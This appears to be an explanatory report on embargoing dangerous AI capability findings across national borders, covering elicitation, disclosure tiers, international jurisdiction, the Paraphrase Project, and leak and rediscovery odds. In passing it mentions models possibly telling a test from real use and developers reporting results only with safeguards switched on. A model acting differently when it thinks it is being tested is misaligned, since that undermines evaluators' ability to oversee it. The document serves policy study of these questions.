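# Enforcing embargoes on dangerous AI capability findings across national borders

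## What an embargo on an AI finding is, and why borders matter

An embargo on an AI finding is a legal or voluntary restriction on publishing evidence that an AI model can do something dangerous. It may last until a fixed date, until an event such as the repair of a vulnerable program, or indefinitely. The aim is to give defenders time to act or to delay adversaries' access to the finding. Embargoes are difficult to enforce partly because the company that builds a model, the people who test it and the servers that carry their reports are often in different countries, and a government's power to stop publication mostly ends at its own border.

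### What evaluators find

Most of these findings come from dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network, help someone build a weapon, or copy itself to other machines. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates them from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to use such abilities. A model that refuses a request in ordinary use may still have the capability, so evaluators try to draw it out by careful prompting or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). They call this elicitation, and doing it well can take expert knowledge and a lot of trial and error.

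Developers test their own models and know them best. Some governments also have testing institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department. The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026; PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) gives its new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Independent groups also test models. Before OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were released more widely, ARC Evals (now METR) tested whether they could spread and sustain themselves without human help.

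Outsiders can evaluate an unreleased model only on the developer's terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Often, evaluators can query a model but cannot inspect its internals. Deeper access raises the risk of leaks, and the paper lists non-disclosure agreements among the safeguards against them. An outside evaluator may therefore have to keep a finding confidential before anyone has judged whether it is dangerous.

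An evaluation can produce a score, such as the share of hacking tasks the model completed or, in an "uplift study", the difference in performance between people working with and without the model. It can also produce step-by-step transcripts of what the model did, the method (prompts, data and tools) that brought the capability out, and a judgement that the model has crossed a threshold. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with participants from 11 countries, treats such thresholds as markers that call for a specific response, for instance once a system can substantially help someone carry out cyberattacks.

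A reader who has the method can try it on another model, while one who has only the judgement learns that the capability is possible. Even that can be very useful to know. Shevlane and colleagues recall the remark that the most important secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Proposals for disclosure tiers, which open some parts of a finding to everyone and others only to vetted readers, are based on this difference between method and judgement.

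### The finding, the model and the flaw

Suppose an evaluator gives a model the code that runs the pumps at a waterworks, and the model discovers a security hole that nobody knew about. It is easy to confuse three things here: the hole in the pump software, the model that discovered it, and the finding that this model can discover holes of this kind when someone prompts it in this way.

Different people control the flaw and the finding, and different events make each safe to publish. The maker of the pump software can patch the flaw, and once the waterworks have installed the patch, describing the flaw does little harm. The developer can withdraw the model or restrict who uses it. Neither step makes the finding harmless. The model can still search other programs after the patch, and the elicitation method may still work on somebody else's model after the withdrawal, a danger that Shevlane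 and colleagues raise. A patch is therefore a sensible release condition (the event that ends an embargo) for the flaw, but often a poor one for the finding.

Legal tools also differ in whether they restrict a model or the publication of information about it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes two American measures of 2026: export controls on Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, and an instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. Export controls on a model do not by themselves stop anyone from describing it, and a model can stay on the market after reports about it stop.

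The distinction between a model and a finding isn't perfectly clear. Shevlane and colleagues list trained models as potentially hazardous information, alongside results, test datasets and elicitation techniques. This makes some sense because a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are a file that people can copy as they copy a paper. But unlike someone who steals the weights, someone who reads the finding still needs a model to use it on before they have the capability.

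### Four elements of an embargo

Any embargo, whether it is a statute or an informal promise, has to settle four matters:

1. What it covers. This may be a single prompt, a whole report, or the fact that a test took place at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes that widest version among its options for outside reviews of AI developers.
2. Whom it binds. A contract binds the people who signed it. A statute binds everyone within its terms, including people who have never heard of the finding.
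3. What ends it. This may be a date, a patch, a new safeguard, or a decision by some reviewer.
4. What happens on breach. Under a statute the answer may be prison or a fine. Under a contract it may be a claim for damages, or no access to the next model. Under an informal understanding it may be nothing worse than a bad name.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a procedure that would put much of this in writing. For each restriction, a review committee signs a form stating who could misuse the material and how, how large the harm might be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, what level of disclosure applies, and when or on what condition the committee will review the restriction. A public log records that the restriction exists and who signed for it. Outsiders may challenge a restriction that is too broad or past its review date. According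 to the paper, without such a procedure the exception for hazardous material could become "a cover for selective opacity". The form handles coverage and duration well, but breaches are harder to deal with because a committee of researchers has few ways to penalize anyone, especially someone abroad.

A legal embargo adds that threat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points to two American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes nuclear weapons design information classified by default, without a case-by-case decision by an official. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid publication of a patent application that has national security implications. A voluntary embargo rests on consent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an agreement with an exit clause, under which the developer may block publication of the findings but the public must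 still learn the purpose and dates of the review. The evaluator chooses whether to sign such an agreement, but a court may well enforce it once signed.

Embargoes also differ in whether they have a clear end point. A temporary embargo can become indefinite without anyone deciding that it should, if its release condition is vague or is never met. The 2026 halt to US test reports carries this risk. Officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing while they put an executive order into effect, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) still described the centre as having stopped.

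### Reasons and costs

An embargo can give defenders time, but only if somebody tells them about the finding, so this kind of embargo combines quick private notice with late publication. *The Singapore Consensus* similarly suggests that a company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse may have an interest in informing others so that they can reduce the risk, but that techniques for eliciting even more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share.

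An embargo can also delay attackers, even when defenders have nothing to do in the meantime. Shevlane and colleagues worry that published results could prompt investment in new weapons programmes, and that a published test dataset could serve as training material for someone seeking the dangerous capability. An embargo that gives defenders time to patch can end when they report that they have finished. Whoever runs one that only delays attackers has to guess when it has stopped being useful, because attackers do not announce that they have caught up.

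An embargo also reduces scrutiny, which weighs against both benefits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that if nothing about a review becomes public, outsiders cannot judge whether the developer dealt with the problems the evaluators raised. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal to one of the main machine-learning conferences, would let a claim in its most restricted class appear as context but not as the basis for a conclusion such as "below threshold". That restriction seems right, and it applies to reassuring and alarming claims alike.

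Developers also have reasons for silence that have nothing to do with safety. Charnock and colleagues mention damage to a company's reputation if worrying behaviour becomes public, and Shevlane and colleagues point out that results can reveal a coming product to competitors. An outsider who sees only that a finding is missing cannot tell whether the developer withheld it for one of these reasons or because of an information hazard, the risk that true information does harm when it spreads.

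An embargo is meant to help defenders, but for as long as it lasts it can also harm those who aren't told about the finding. Every list of trusted recipients leaves someone out, perhaps a small software firm, a hospital or a foreign ministry, and defenders in other countries are the easiest to leave out. Restricting information can also hamper research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this problem for chemical and biological risks, where much of the relevant data is classified. Researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons, or who publish the results, may inadvertently break national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention. Many therefore test harmless substitutes, such as the synthesis of a pharmaceutical, which leaves the size of the risk more uncertain.

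### One finding in three countries

People in Britain may know about a weakness in an American model before any American official does. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI issued with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic issued with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI and none found by its American counterpart, CAISI.

International lawyers distinguish a state's jurisdiction to prescribe, which is the power to make its law apply to certain people or conduct, from its jurisdiction to enforce, which is the power to compel compliance and punish disobedience. These definitions come from the American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook on international law.

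A state's power to prescribe rules can extend far beyond its borders. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* lists five grounds that states generally accept: the conduct took place on the state's territory, one of its nationals did it, one of its nationals was the victim, the conduct threatened the state's security, or it belongs to a small class of crimes, such as piracy and genocide, that any state may prosecute. Enforcement has no comparable list. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. In practice, the other state usually has to agree.

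In the waterworks example, a researcher in country A ran the evaluation, and her co-author in country B has a copy of the draft. The government of A forbids publication. The co-author posts the paper anyway, and a hosting company in country C mirrors it by putting a copy on its own server.

The researcher is the only one of the three people who did not publish. Country A can compel her because she is on its territory, where its law applies to her and its police can reach her. If its constitution allows, it can order her in advance not to publish, seize her computer, and fine or imprison her if she disobeys.

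A has a decent argument that its law applies to the co-author, but very little means of enforcing it. If he is a citizen of A, his nationality is enough. If he is a foreigner, A may argue that the posting threatened its security or had effects inside A. How far effects alone can support a claim is disputed. In 1945 a US appeals court, quoted by the American Society of International Law, called it settled law that a state may impose liability for conduct abroad that has consequences at home. Ryngaert doubts that an effect alone is enough in criminal law, and observes that a person who uploads something cannot know every criminal law in the world. States still stretch these grounds. Hong Kong's national security law of 2020 covers offences that non-residents commit against Hong Kong from outside it, and in 2013 a US court accepted jurisdiction in a foreign bribery case because emails had passed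 through a server in the United States.

Even if A wins this argument completely, it still cannot send its police into B. It can ask B to extradite the co-author, but B may refuse because posting the paper isn't a crime there, or because B regards it as protected speech. A can then enforce its law against him only if he travels to A or keeps money there.

A has even less control over the host in C, which signed nothing and may never have heard of the ban. A cannot act against the host's server unless C agrees. It has more leverage if the host also has an office, assets or customers in A. Western states increasingly order internet companies within their reach to hand over data that the companies store abroad, and Ryngaert regards the legality of this under international law as unsettled. An order to remove a paper differs from an order to hand over data, but it would also rely on A's power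 over a company to affect what is on a server outside A's reach.

A confidentiality agreement might have worked somewhat better than A's order. Private parties can choose in advance which court will hear their disputes, so if the co-author had signed an agreement naming the courts of B, the other party could have sued him at home, without A having to enforce anything abroad. The agreement would still not have bound the host in C, and an award of damages would not have removed the paper from the server. A's best chance came earlier, before the researcher sent the full draft to B, when she could still choose which parts of the finding to share with her co-author.

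## Deciding which parts of a finding to withhold

Before the researcher in the waterworks example sends anything abroad, she can divide the finding into a headline (a model discovered a security hole in pump software), a score, the name of the model, the prompts and tools that brought the capability out, and the transcripts. Waterworks need to know that they have a problem, but publishing everything would also give readers the method. Several proposals therefore decide who sees each part by how much it would help someone misuse a model.

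### Three tiers for biology evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, offers one such scheme. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* covers tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. An asterisk in the table marks an item whose tier may change with the test result.

| Tier | Who sees it | What belongs there |
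|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question; scientific field; methods in outline; full methods for public benchmarks; profile of human participants; models tested\*; sample tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors, third-party facilitators | Full threat models (who might do harm, and how)\*; methods in depth; detailed interpretation of results\*; techniques for enhancing the model\* |
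| 3. Private | The developer and others who need the information to guard against the risk, sometimes including government agencies | Specific weaknesses of a model\*; training data; private datasets |

The scheme is precautionary, so information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it is safe. The asterisks matter a lot in practice. An evaluator would normally name the model, but the Forum advises against it if the test reveals an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. The advice is less clear for a model already on the market, because the Forum also favours naming such models so that outside security experts can help. The Forum describes its guidelines as general rather than absolute, and in this case the evaluator has to choose whether to name the model.

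Details of a specific weakness may go to a wider audience once the developer has patched it, or after a preset period such as 12 months. A patch is a better release condition here than in the waterworks case because it repairs the model itself, though other companies' models may stay vulnerable.

### Vouching for what readers cannot see

If a developer reports that its model failed a test, readers can't tell whether the model or the test was weak unless they know how hard the testers tried. That information would often help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmark tests, with 28 criteria that readers can use to grade a developer's report. The developer may omit hazardous detail that a criterion calls for, without losing marks, if it states in the report that it gave the detail to an independent party,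 such as a government AI security institute. That party must then supply an attestation, a statement about the material for readers who cannot see it.

The choice of what to withhold matters most for elicitation. STREAM normally gives full marks only to reports that describe in detail the prompts, the tools, any fine-tuning data and the limits on computing time. A developer may omit techniques for defeating safeguards if at least one outside party has them. If only sensitive details could show that the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's capabilities, the outside party attests to this instead. A developer can also redact part of an item. STREAM's example of a well-reported test question blacks out the organism and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see the question's form, the rough length of the missing passages and how difficult the question was compared with the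 rest of the test.

An attestation's value depends on what the attester checked. STREAM grades the quality of the reporting and leaves readers to spot a poor test themselves. They can't do that when the details are redacted, so an attester who only confirms receiving a file adds little. The attester must also be free to speak. In 2026 CAISI was under instruction to stop publishing its assessments, so it might have been unable to supply a statement. An American developer could then have turned to a private evaluator or a foreign institute, but using a foreign institute would have meant sending the hazardous details across a border.

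### A committee and a public log

STREAM lets the developer decide what is too hazardous to publish. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* would give that decision to a committee of at least three: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the field. A company may replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge is proprietary, but it still needs a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. For claims that will be used to justify releasing a model, the paper recommends a standing body with recorded minutes, like the boards that review the ethics of medical research.

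The committee chooses among four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, access for vetted outsiders, and delayed release. Even with a delayed release, the authors announce at once that a restriction exists and why. A missing answer on the committee's signed form is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. The public log lists the signatories, the disclosure level, the categories of material withheld and the date of the next review. For the waterworks study, the entry might list prompts and transcripts as withheld by the authors but open to vetted researchers who apply, with the next committee review in March.

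The log is public because nobody can challenge a restriction they have never heard of. It names the committee members, which gives challengers someone to address and members a reason to be careful. A challenge sends the case to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the first decision. This is sensible, but it means more people read the dangerous material. With committees of three, a single challenge raises the number of readers from three to at least five. The paper tested its scoring system on eight published papers but did not test the committee, so how well any of this would work is unknown.

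According to the paper, announcing a restriction lets outsiders audit it and doesn't defeat its purpose. This is true if the prompts themselves are the danger, but much less true if it is dangerous for people to learn that such prompts exist.

### When the news itself is the hazard

The content of a finding is whatever a reader could use directly, such as prompts, transcripts or data. Its existence is the fact that someone got the result. The old remark that the biggest secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built refers to this second kind of information.

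Reporting that an attack works can help an attacker even if the report withholds the method. An attacker with limited time has to choose among many ideas, most of which will fail. Suppose he thinks one idea has a 5 percent chance of working and would take six months to try. He will probably try something else. If he then reads that an evaluator has made it work, he might raise his estimate to 50 percent, allowing for the evaluator's greater skill, and decide it is worth the six months. The Frontier Model Forum worries more broadly that a report on how people might misuse AI can make more of them aware of the possibility, which it calls an attention hazard.

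A claim that a capability exists can also be more or less specific. An attacker who learns only that some model has the capability still faces a long search, but one who learns that a particular model has it after fine-tuning knows where to begin. The Forum's tiers roughly follow this difference. A developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold may still publish the overall level of risk. It may tell trusted networks that some model is exploitable, without naming the model or the method, and it keeps the specific weakness private.

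Omitting details from a report can also reveal that a dangerous capability exists. The Forum reports that some experts want more detail from a developer that claims its model lacks a capability, because there is less to hide and outsiders need to check the claim. This is reasonable for any one report, but if developers publish full details whenever a model is harmless, readers will infer that a model is probably dangerous when its report has gaps. An evaluator could weaken that inference by deciding before the test which details to withhold regardless of the result, but this would make reassuring results harder to check.

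When an embargo has to hold in several countries, it is much harder to hide that a finding exists than to hide its details. Leaking a dataset requires copying and sending a file, but anyone who knows about a result can reveal its existence in one sentence at a conference. Other groups may also guess that the result exists or reach it themselves. Defenders often need to know about it too, since a company that doesn't know its safeguards are failing won't repair them.

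### The Paraphrase Project

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project kept a finding confidential for about two years and still restricts part of it. The finding concerns software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. In the fall of 2023, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry that open-source AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software would miss them. Computer-based tests showed that this was possible.

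According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team then followed a procedure from cybersecurity, where researchers keep a newly discovered flaw confidential until a patch is available. For ten months, the team worked confidentially with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to create and distribute patches for the screening software. The team's paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, after the patches were in wide use.

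The paper made public that AI tools had got past the screening and that the patches had improved it, but Microsoft withheld the more hazardous data and code. It had consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts about what to release. Some wanted everything public so that researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. Microsoft sorted the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to critical software. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access, and an endowment from Microsoft pays for this indefinitely. The arrangement also provides for lifting restrictions when the risk subsides, and for a successor if IBBIS can't continue.

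A researcher who wants restricted material tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she intends to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. If it approves, she signs a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before she receives anything. Microsoft does not list nationality among the criteria, so a scientist in Nairobi would apply in the same way as one in Boston. But the committee will probably find some affiliations easier to check, and a legitimate applicant from a little-known institute may struggle to prove her legitimacy. Microsoft says the review ensures that only legitimate scientists get access. That is a strong claim, because the review starts from what applicants say about themselves.

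If she passes the data on, IBBIS can do little. It could presumably refuse her further requests, and someone might sue her for breach of the agreement in a country whose courts have authority over her. Microsoft's description lists no penalties. As in the waterworks example, winning in court would not bring the data back. The agreement also might not protect the data if her own government ordered her to hand it over. Most of the protection comes earlier, from the committee's review and from the tiers, because someone with access only to a lower tier can't leak data from a higher one.

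Other restricted datasets rely on a simpler promise. CAIS and SecureBio, two safety organisations, hold a collection of biology papers for testing methods that make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Applicants fill in an online form naming their institutions and collaborators, and by applying agree not to distribute the collection without permission.

IBBIS has a connection to the study whose data it guards. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS as a contributor, alongside people from the synthesis companies Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience. This connection gives IBBIS the knowledge to judge requests, but it is a weakness if a researcher thinks the tiers are too strict, and Microsoft's description mentions no way to appeal.

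A bigger problem is that the scheme covers the data but not the tools. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), reports that most users can access powerful biological AI models without encountering any guardrails. A capable person who has read the *Science* paper can therefore try to repeat the work without asking IBBIS. Withholding the data still helps by making that slower and more expensive, but it doesn't prevent it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes an NTI proposal to tier access to the tools as well, based on the risk each one poses.

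### The case for openness

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) argues for publishing much more. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had helped set up ARC Evals and wrote at the team's request, but the views were his own. ARC Evals had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without including transcripts, details of the agents it built from these models (programs in which a model takes many steps towards a goal), or much about their strengths and weaknesses. Christiano thought it should eventually share considerably more of this information.

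His main reason is that underestimating AI is dangerous. A developer that thinks its model is weak will spend too little on security, and may wrongly assume that the model can't distinguish a test from real use. Governments react to evidence of what models can do, so withholding that evidence delays their reaction. Publication also mostly informs outsiders, because people who build language models already have a good sense of their abilities. He weighs these benefits against the harm of speeding up AI development, since impressive results attract investment and may help researchers make faster progress. He estimates that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm, but calls this a wild guess.

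He estimates that the harm is small, partly because progress made now uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. For agents, he guesses that speeding AI up by one day today gives back half a day later, when AI is more powerful and a day of preparation is worth about twice as much. On those figures, the loss and the gain cancel out. He is sympathetic to estimates from 0 days, which would make the acceleration a pure loss, to 0.9 days, which would make it a net gain.

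Christiano is writing about AI takeover, and his argument doesn't transfer easily to biological weapons or cyberattacks. A later slowdown can partly make up for faster investment now, but nothing similar can make up for an attack. A report that informs outsiders such as legislators can also inform attackers who don't build models themselves.

For many items this conflict is smaller than it seems, because legislators mainly need results and attackers mainly need methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* compares this with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and adverse events but not how to synthesise the drug. Elicitation techniques are much harder to classify, since outsiders need them to judge a test and attackers could use them. The Frontier Model Forum says many experts wanted these techniques public, but it found too little agreement to put them in Tier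 1. It suggests publishing the number of hours spent, or general principles such as the use of tools. Hours are a poor measure of skill, so an attestation from someone who has seen the techniques is probably a better compromise.

### Hazard or embarrassment

A developer could withhold an embarrassing result and call it hazardous. Reputational and security reasons for secrecy are easy to mix. Charnock and colleagues put reputational damage under the same heading as leaks that would help adversaries, and one non-disclosure agreement will often prevent both. The Forum's own tiers keep training data private partly to prevent misuse and partly for proprietary reasons.

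Companies have also hidden bad results before. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. In AI, they warn of developers that report results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. These examples show that companies have a motive to hide bad results and sometimes act on it, but none involves an AI developer passing off an embarrassing result as an information hazard.

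The Paraphrase Project is some evidence that organizations don't withhold findings only to avoid embarrassment. The weakness was in software that DNA synthesis companies used to screen orders, so Microsoft had little to be embarrassed about, but it still held data back. The synthesis companies had more reason to keep the failure quiet, and two of them had people on the project, but the failure still became public once the patches were in use.

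Outsiders can't observe a developer's motives, but they can see which parts of a finding are missing. Hazard is a good reason to withhold prompts, transcripts and the details of a weakness, but usually a poor reason to withhold the overall level of risk, which is also the part most likely to embarrass the company. A developer that publishes a high level of risk and withholds the method is probably worried about misuse, while one that withholds both deserves more suspicion. A restriction that outlasts the hazard is also suspicious, because a finding can still embarrass the company after a patch has made it safe to publish. This reasoning fails if revealing that the finding exists would itself be hazardous, because the developer then has an honest reason to withhold even the level of risk. In that case, only someone who has seen the material can tell whether the hazard justifies the secrecy.

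Some companies' rules distinguish hazardous information from embarrassing information. Conjecture, an AI company, has an *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) for its staff and collaborators that covers hazardous information about AI capabilities and expressly excludes public-relations and reputational hazards. An employee can cite that exclusion in an argument, but outsiders can't check whether the company follows it. The form in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* is more useful here because it requires a statement of who could misuse the material and how, signed by an independent reviewer. Reputational harm doesn't meet that requirement. A government institute could act as the reviewer, including for a foreign developer or where a statute allows redactions. But institutes test unreleased models on the developer's terms, and they may hesitate to embarrass a company when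 they want access to its next model.

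## How long a finding stays secret

Every reviewer, attester and committee member who checks a restriction has to learn something about the finding, and any of them could reveal it. A leak is a disclosure by someone who received the finding under the embargo. Secrecy can also end through rediscovery, when someone outside the embargo reaches the same finding independently. A simple formula helps show which danger matters more in a given case.

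### A formula for secrecy

Suppose that n people hold a finding, and that each has probability p of leaking it before the embargo ends. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks is $(1-p)^n$. For rediscovery, suppose that the chance of no outsider having found it falls by half every h days, so that h is a half-life. After t days that chance is $2^{-t/h}$. Multiplying the two gives S, the chance that the finding is still secret:

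$$S = (1-p)^n \times 2^{-t/h}$$

In an illustrative case, fifty people hold a finding for 90 days, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks it is 0.61. If the rediscovery half-life is 120 days, the chance that nobody else rediscovers it in that time is 0.59. The chance that the finding stays secret for the full 90 days is the product of the two, 0.36.

The table keeps p at 1 percent and the embargo at 90 days, and varies the number of holders and the half-life.

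| Holders | Half-life 30 days | Half-life 120 days | Half-life 480 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Around the middle of the table, the number of holders and the half-life matter about equally. Doubling the holders to 100 lowers the chance that the finding stays secret from 0.36 to 0.22, and halving the half-life to 60 days lowers it to 0.21. Shortening the list of holders helps most when the finding is hard to reproduce. With a half-life of 480 days, cutting the list from 50 people to 10 raises the chance from 0.53 to 0.79. With a half-life of 30 days, the same cut barely helps, because the finding would stay secret only one time in eight even if a single person held it and never talked.

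If leaks and rediscoveries happen at a steady rate, the embargo in the example has a 71 percent chance of lasting 30 days and less than a 2 percent chance of lasting a year. Whoever runs an embargo can choose its length and the number of holders, and can probably lower p somewhat by vetting people. They have little control over the half-life, because it depends on how many outsiders are looking and how good their tools are.

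The formula assumes that people leak independently, which is often false. If all fifty people keep the draft on one server, and the only danger is a 1 percent chance that someone breaks into it, the chance of no leak is 0.99 instead of 0.61. A long list can also make each person less careful, since it's harder to trace a leak to one of 200 people than to one of ten. In that case p rises with n, and the formula overestimates the chance of no leak. Leaks and rediscovery aren't independent either, because a rumour that a finding exists can shorten the half-life.

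### The unilateralist's curse

Some people who break an embargo are careless or want money, but others sincerely believe the world would be better off knowing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but they disagree about whether the action would help. The action goes ahead if even one member favours it, so the person with the highest estimate of its value decides for the whole group, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

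In this model, each person's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. Suppose publishing a finding is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A person judging alone would wrongly decide to publish about 16 percent of the time. If four people can each publish, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with ten people it is over 80 percent. The algebra is the same as for leaks, except that p is now the chance that an honest person misjudges. The average of the ten estimates would be more accurate than any one of them, but any one person can publish regardless of the average.

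One of their examples is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. He decided to tell nobody, though he correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. When war broke out, he came to think that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case suggests that p can change suddenly during an embargo, because events change people's minds about whether secrecy is right.

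Adding countries makes the curse worse because more people can publish and their judgements vary more. Suppose that four people in country A hold the waterworks finding, and four in country B join them. If the newcomers' judgements vary no more than the first group's, the chance of a mistaken publication in the model rises from about 50 to 75 percent. But people in B may worry about different adversaries, or live where no waterworks uses that make of pump. If this doubles the standard deviation of everyone's errors, the chance rises to about 95 percent. With the same doubling but only four people, it would be 77 percent. Real states also have conflicting interests, which the model leaves out.

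National law doesn't solve this. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in such a group could defer to existing laws, but note that this creates a new unilateralist's curse between nations, because the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. The co-author in country B who posts the waterworks paper may be fully complying with his own country's law.

Wrongly deciding to publish is also harder to correct than wrongly deciding to withhold. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that withheld information can still be released later, but not taken back once it is out. Britain discovered this when it tried to suppress the memoir *Spycatcher* after publication abroad.

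Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies, each of which is awkward for a hazardous finding:

- The holders can pool their information and reasoning before anyone acts. But the discussion may itself spread the hazard.
- Each holder can demand a safety margin. If the possible values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two people is to act only when the estimate exceeds 0.54, and for four people only when it exceeds 1. This requires no communication, but a holder has to know roughly how many others could publish, which is hard when some of them are abroad.
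- The holders can vote and accept the result. A majority vote follows the middle estimate instead of the highest one, but it binds only those who agree to it.

An embargo that every participating state must agree to lift would have the opposite problem. It would tend to last too long, because the most pessimistic state could block the decision to lift it.

A more basic objection is that people who defied their peers have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history does not clearly support their advice. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember, and that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting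 too much deference to authority. The objection seems strongest when a company has restricted a finding to avoid embarrassment, and much weaker when the finding is a working method of attack.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery is harder to estimate because the people running an embargo know who holds the finding but not what outsiders are finding. The best data come from software flaws. Heartbleed, a serious hole in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for a little over two years until two groups found it within days of each other in 2014. Several teams also found the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown independently.

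In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for such duplicates in the records of the browsers Chrome and Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. They collected 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties had reported it. In practice, the second report had to arrive before a patch made the flaw public, because after that people have little reason to report it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7 percent overall, with 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for Android and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL. An earlier version gave higher rates for the two browsers. It had relied on Chrome's own duplicate labels, some of which came from the same person reporting twice or from Google's automatic testing, so the team rechecked them by hand.

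Ablon and Bogart (2017) found much lower rates in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND Corporation. They obtained a private collection of more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) dating from 2002 to 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since discovered and disclosed. The median share was 0.87 percent over 90 days and 5.76 percent over a year. When they treated all 14 years as a single period, the share was 40 percent. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, though a quarter lasted less than 18 months.

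The studies' results differ partly because they sampled different flaws. The RAND collection resembled what a sophisticated state might keep for its own operations, whereas Herr and colleagues used flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, many of which were probably easier to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, which runs schemes that pay for bug reports, suggest that the type of flaw matters. Its customers received duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of the most severe flaws and 28.1 percent of those one level down. The studies also counted different events, since Herr and colleagues counted any flaw reported by more than one person, while Ablon and Bogart counted only public disclosures of flaws already in one private collection. People who look for flaws to use secretly may also use different techniques from people who look for flaws to report.

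Both methods miss anyone who finds a flaw and says nothing, and those people are the greatest concern for an embargo. The methods can also overcount independent discoveries. Herr and colleagues admit that the discoveries they counted may not be independent, because researchers watch where others have found flaws and look in the same place.

Someone rediscovered 20.2 percent of Android flaws within three months, which by the formula implies a half-life of about nine months. Chrome's 9.5 percent implies about 20 months, and RAND's 90-day figure implies almost 20 years. But a constant half-life doesn't fit these data well. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the rediscoveries within a year came in the first month. Patching probably explains some of this, because it removes flaws from the count, but the pattern still suggests that others are most likely to rediscover a finding when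 it is new.

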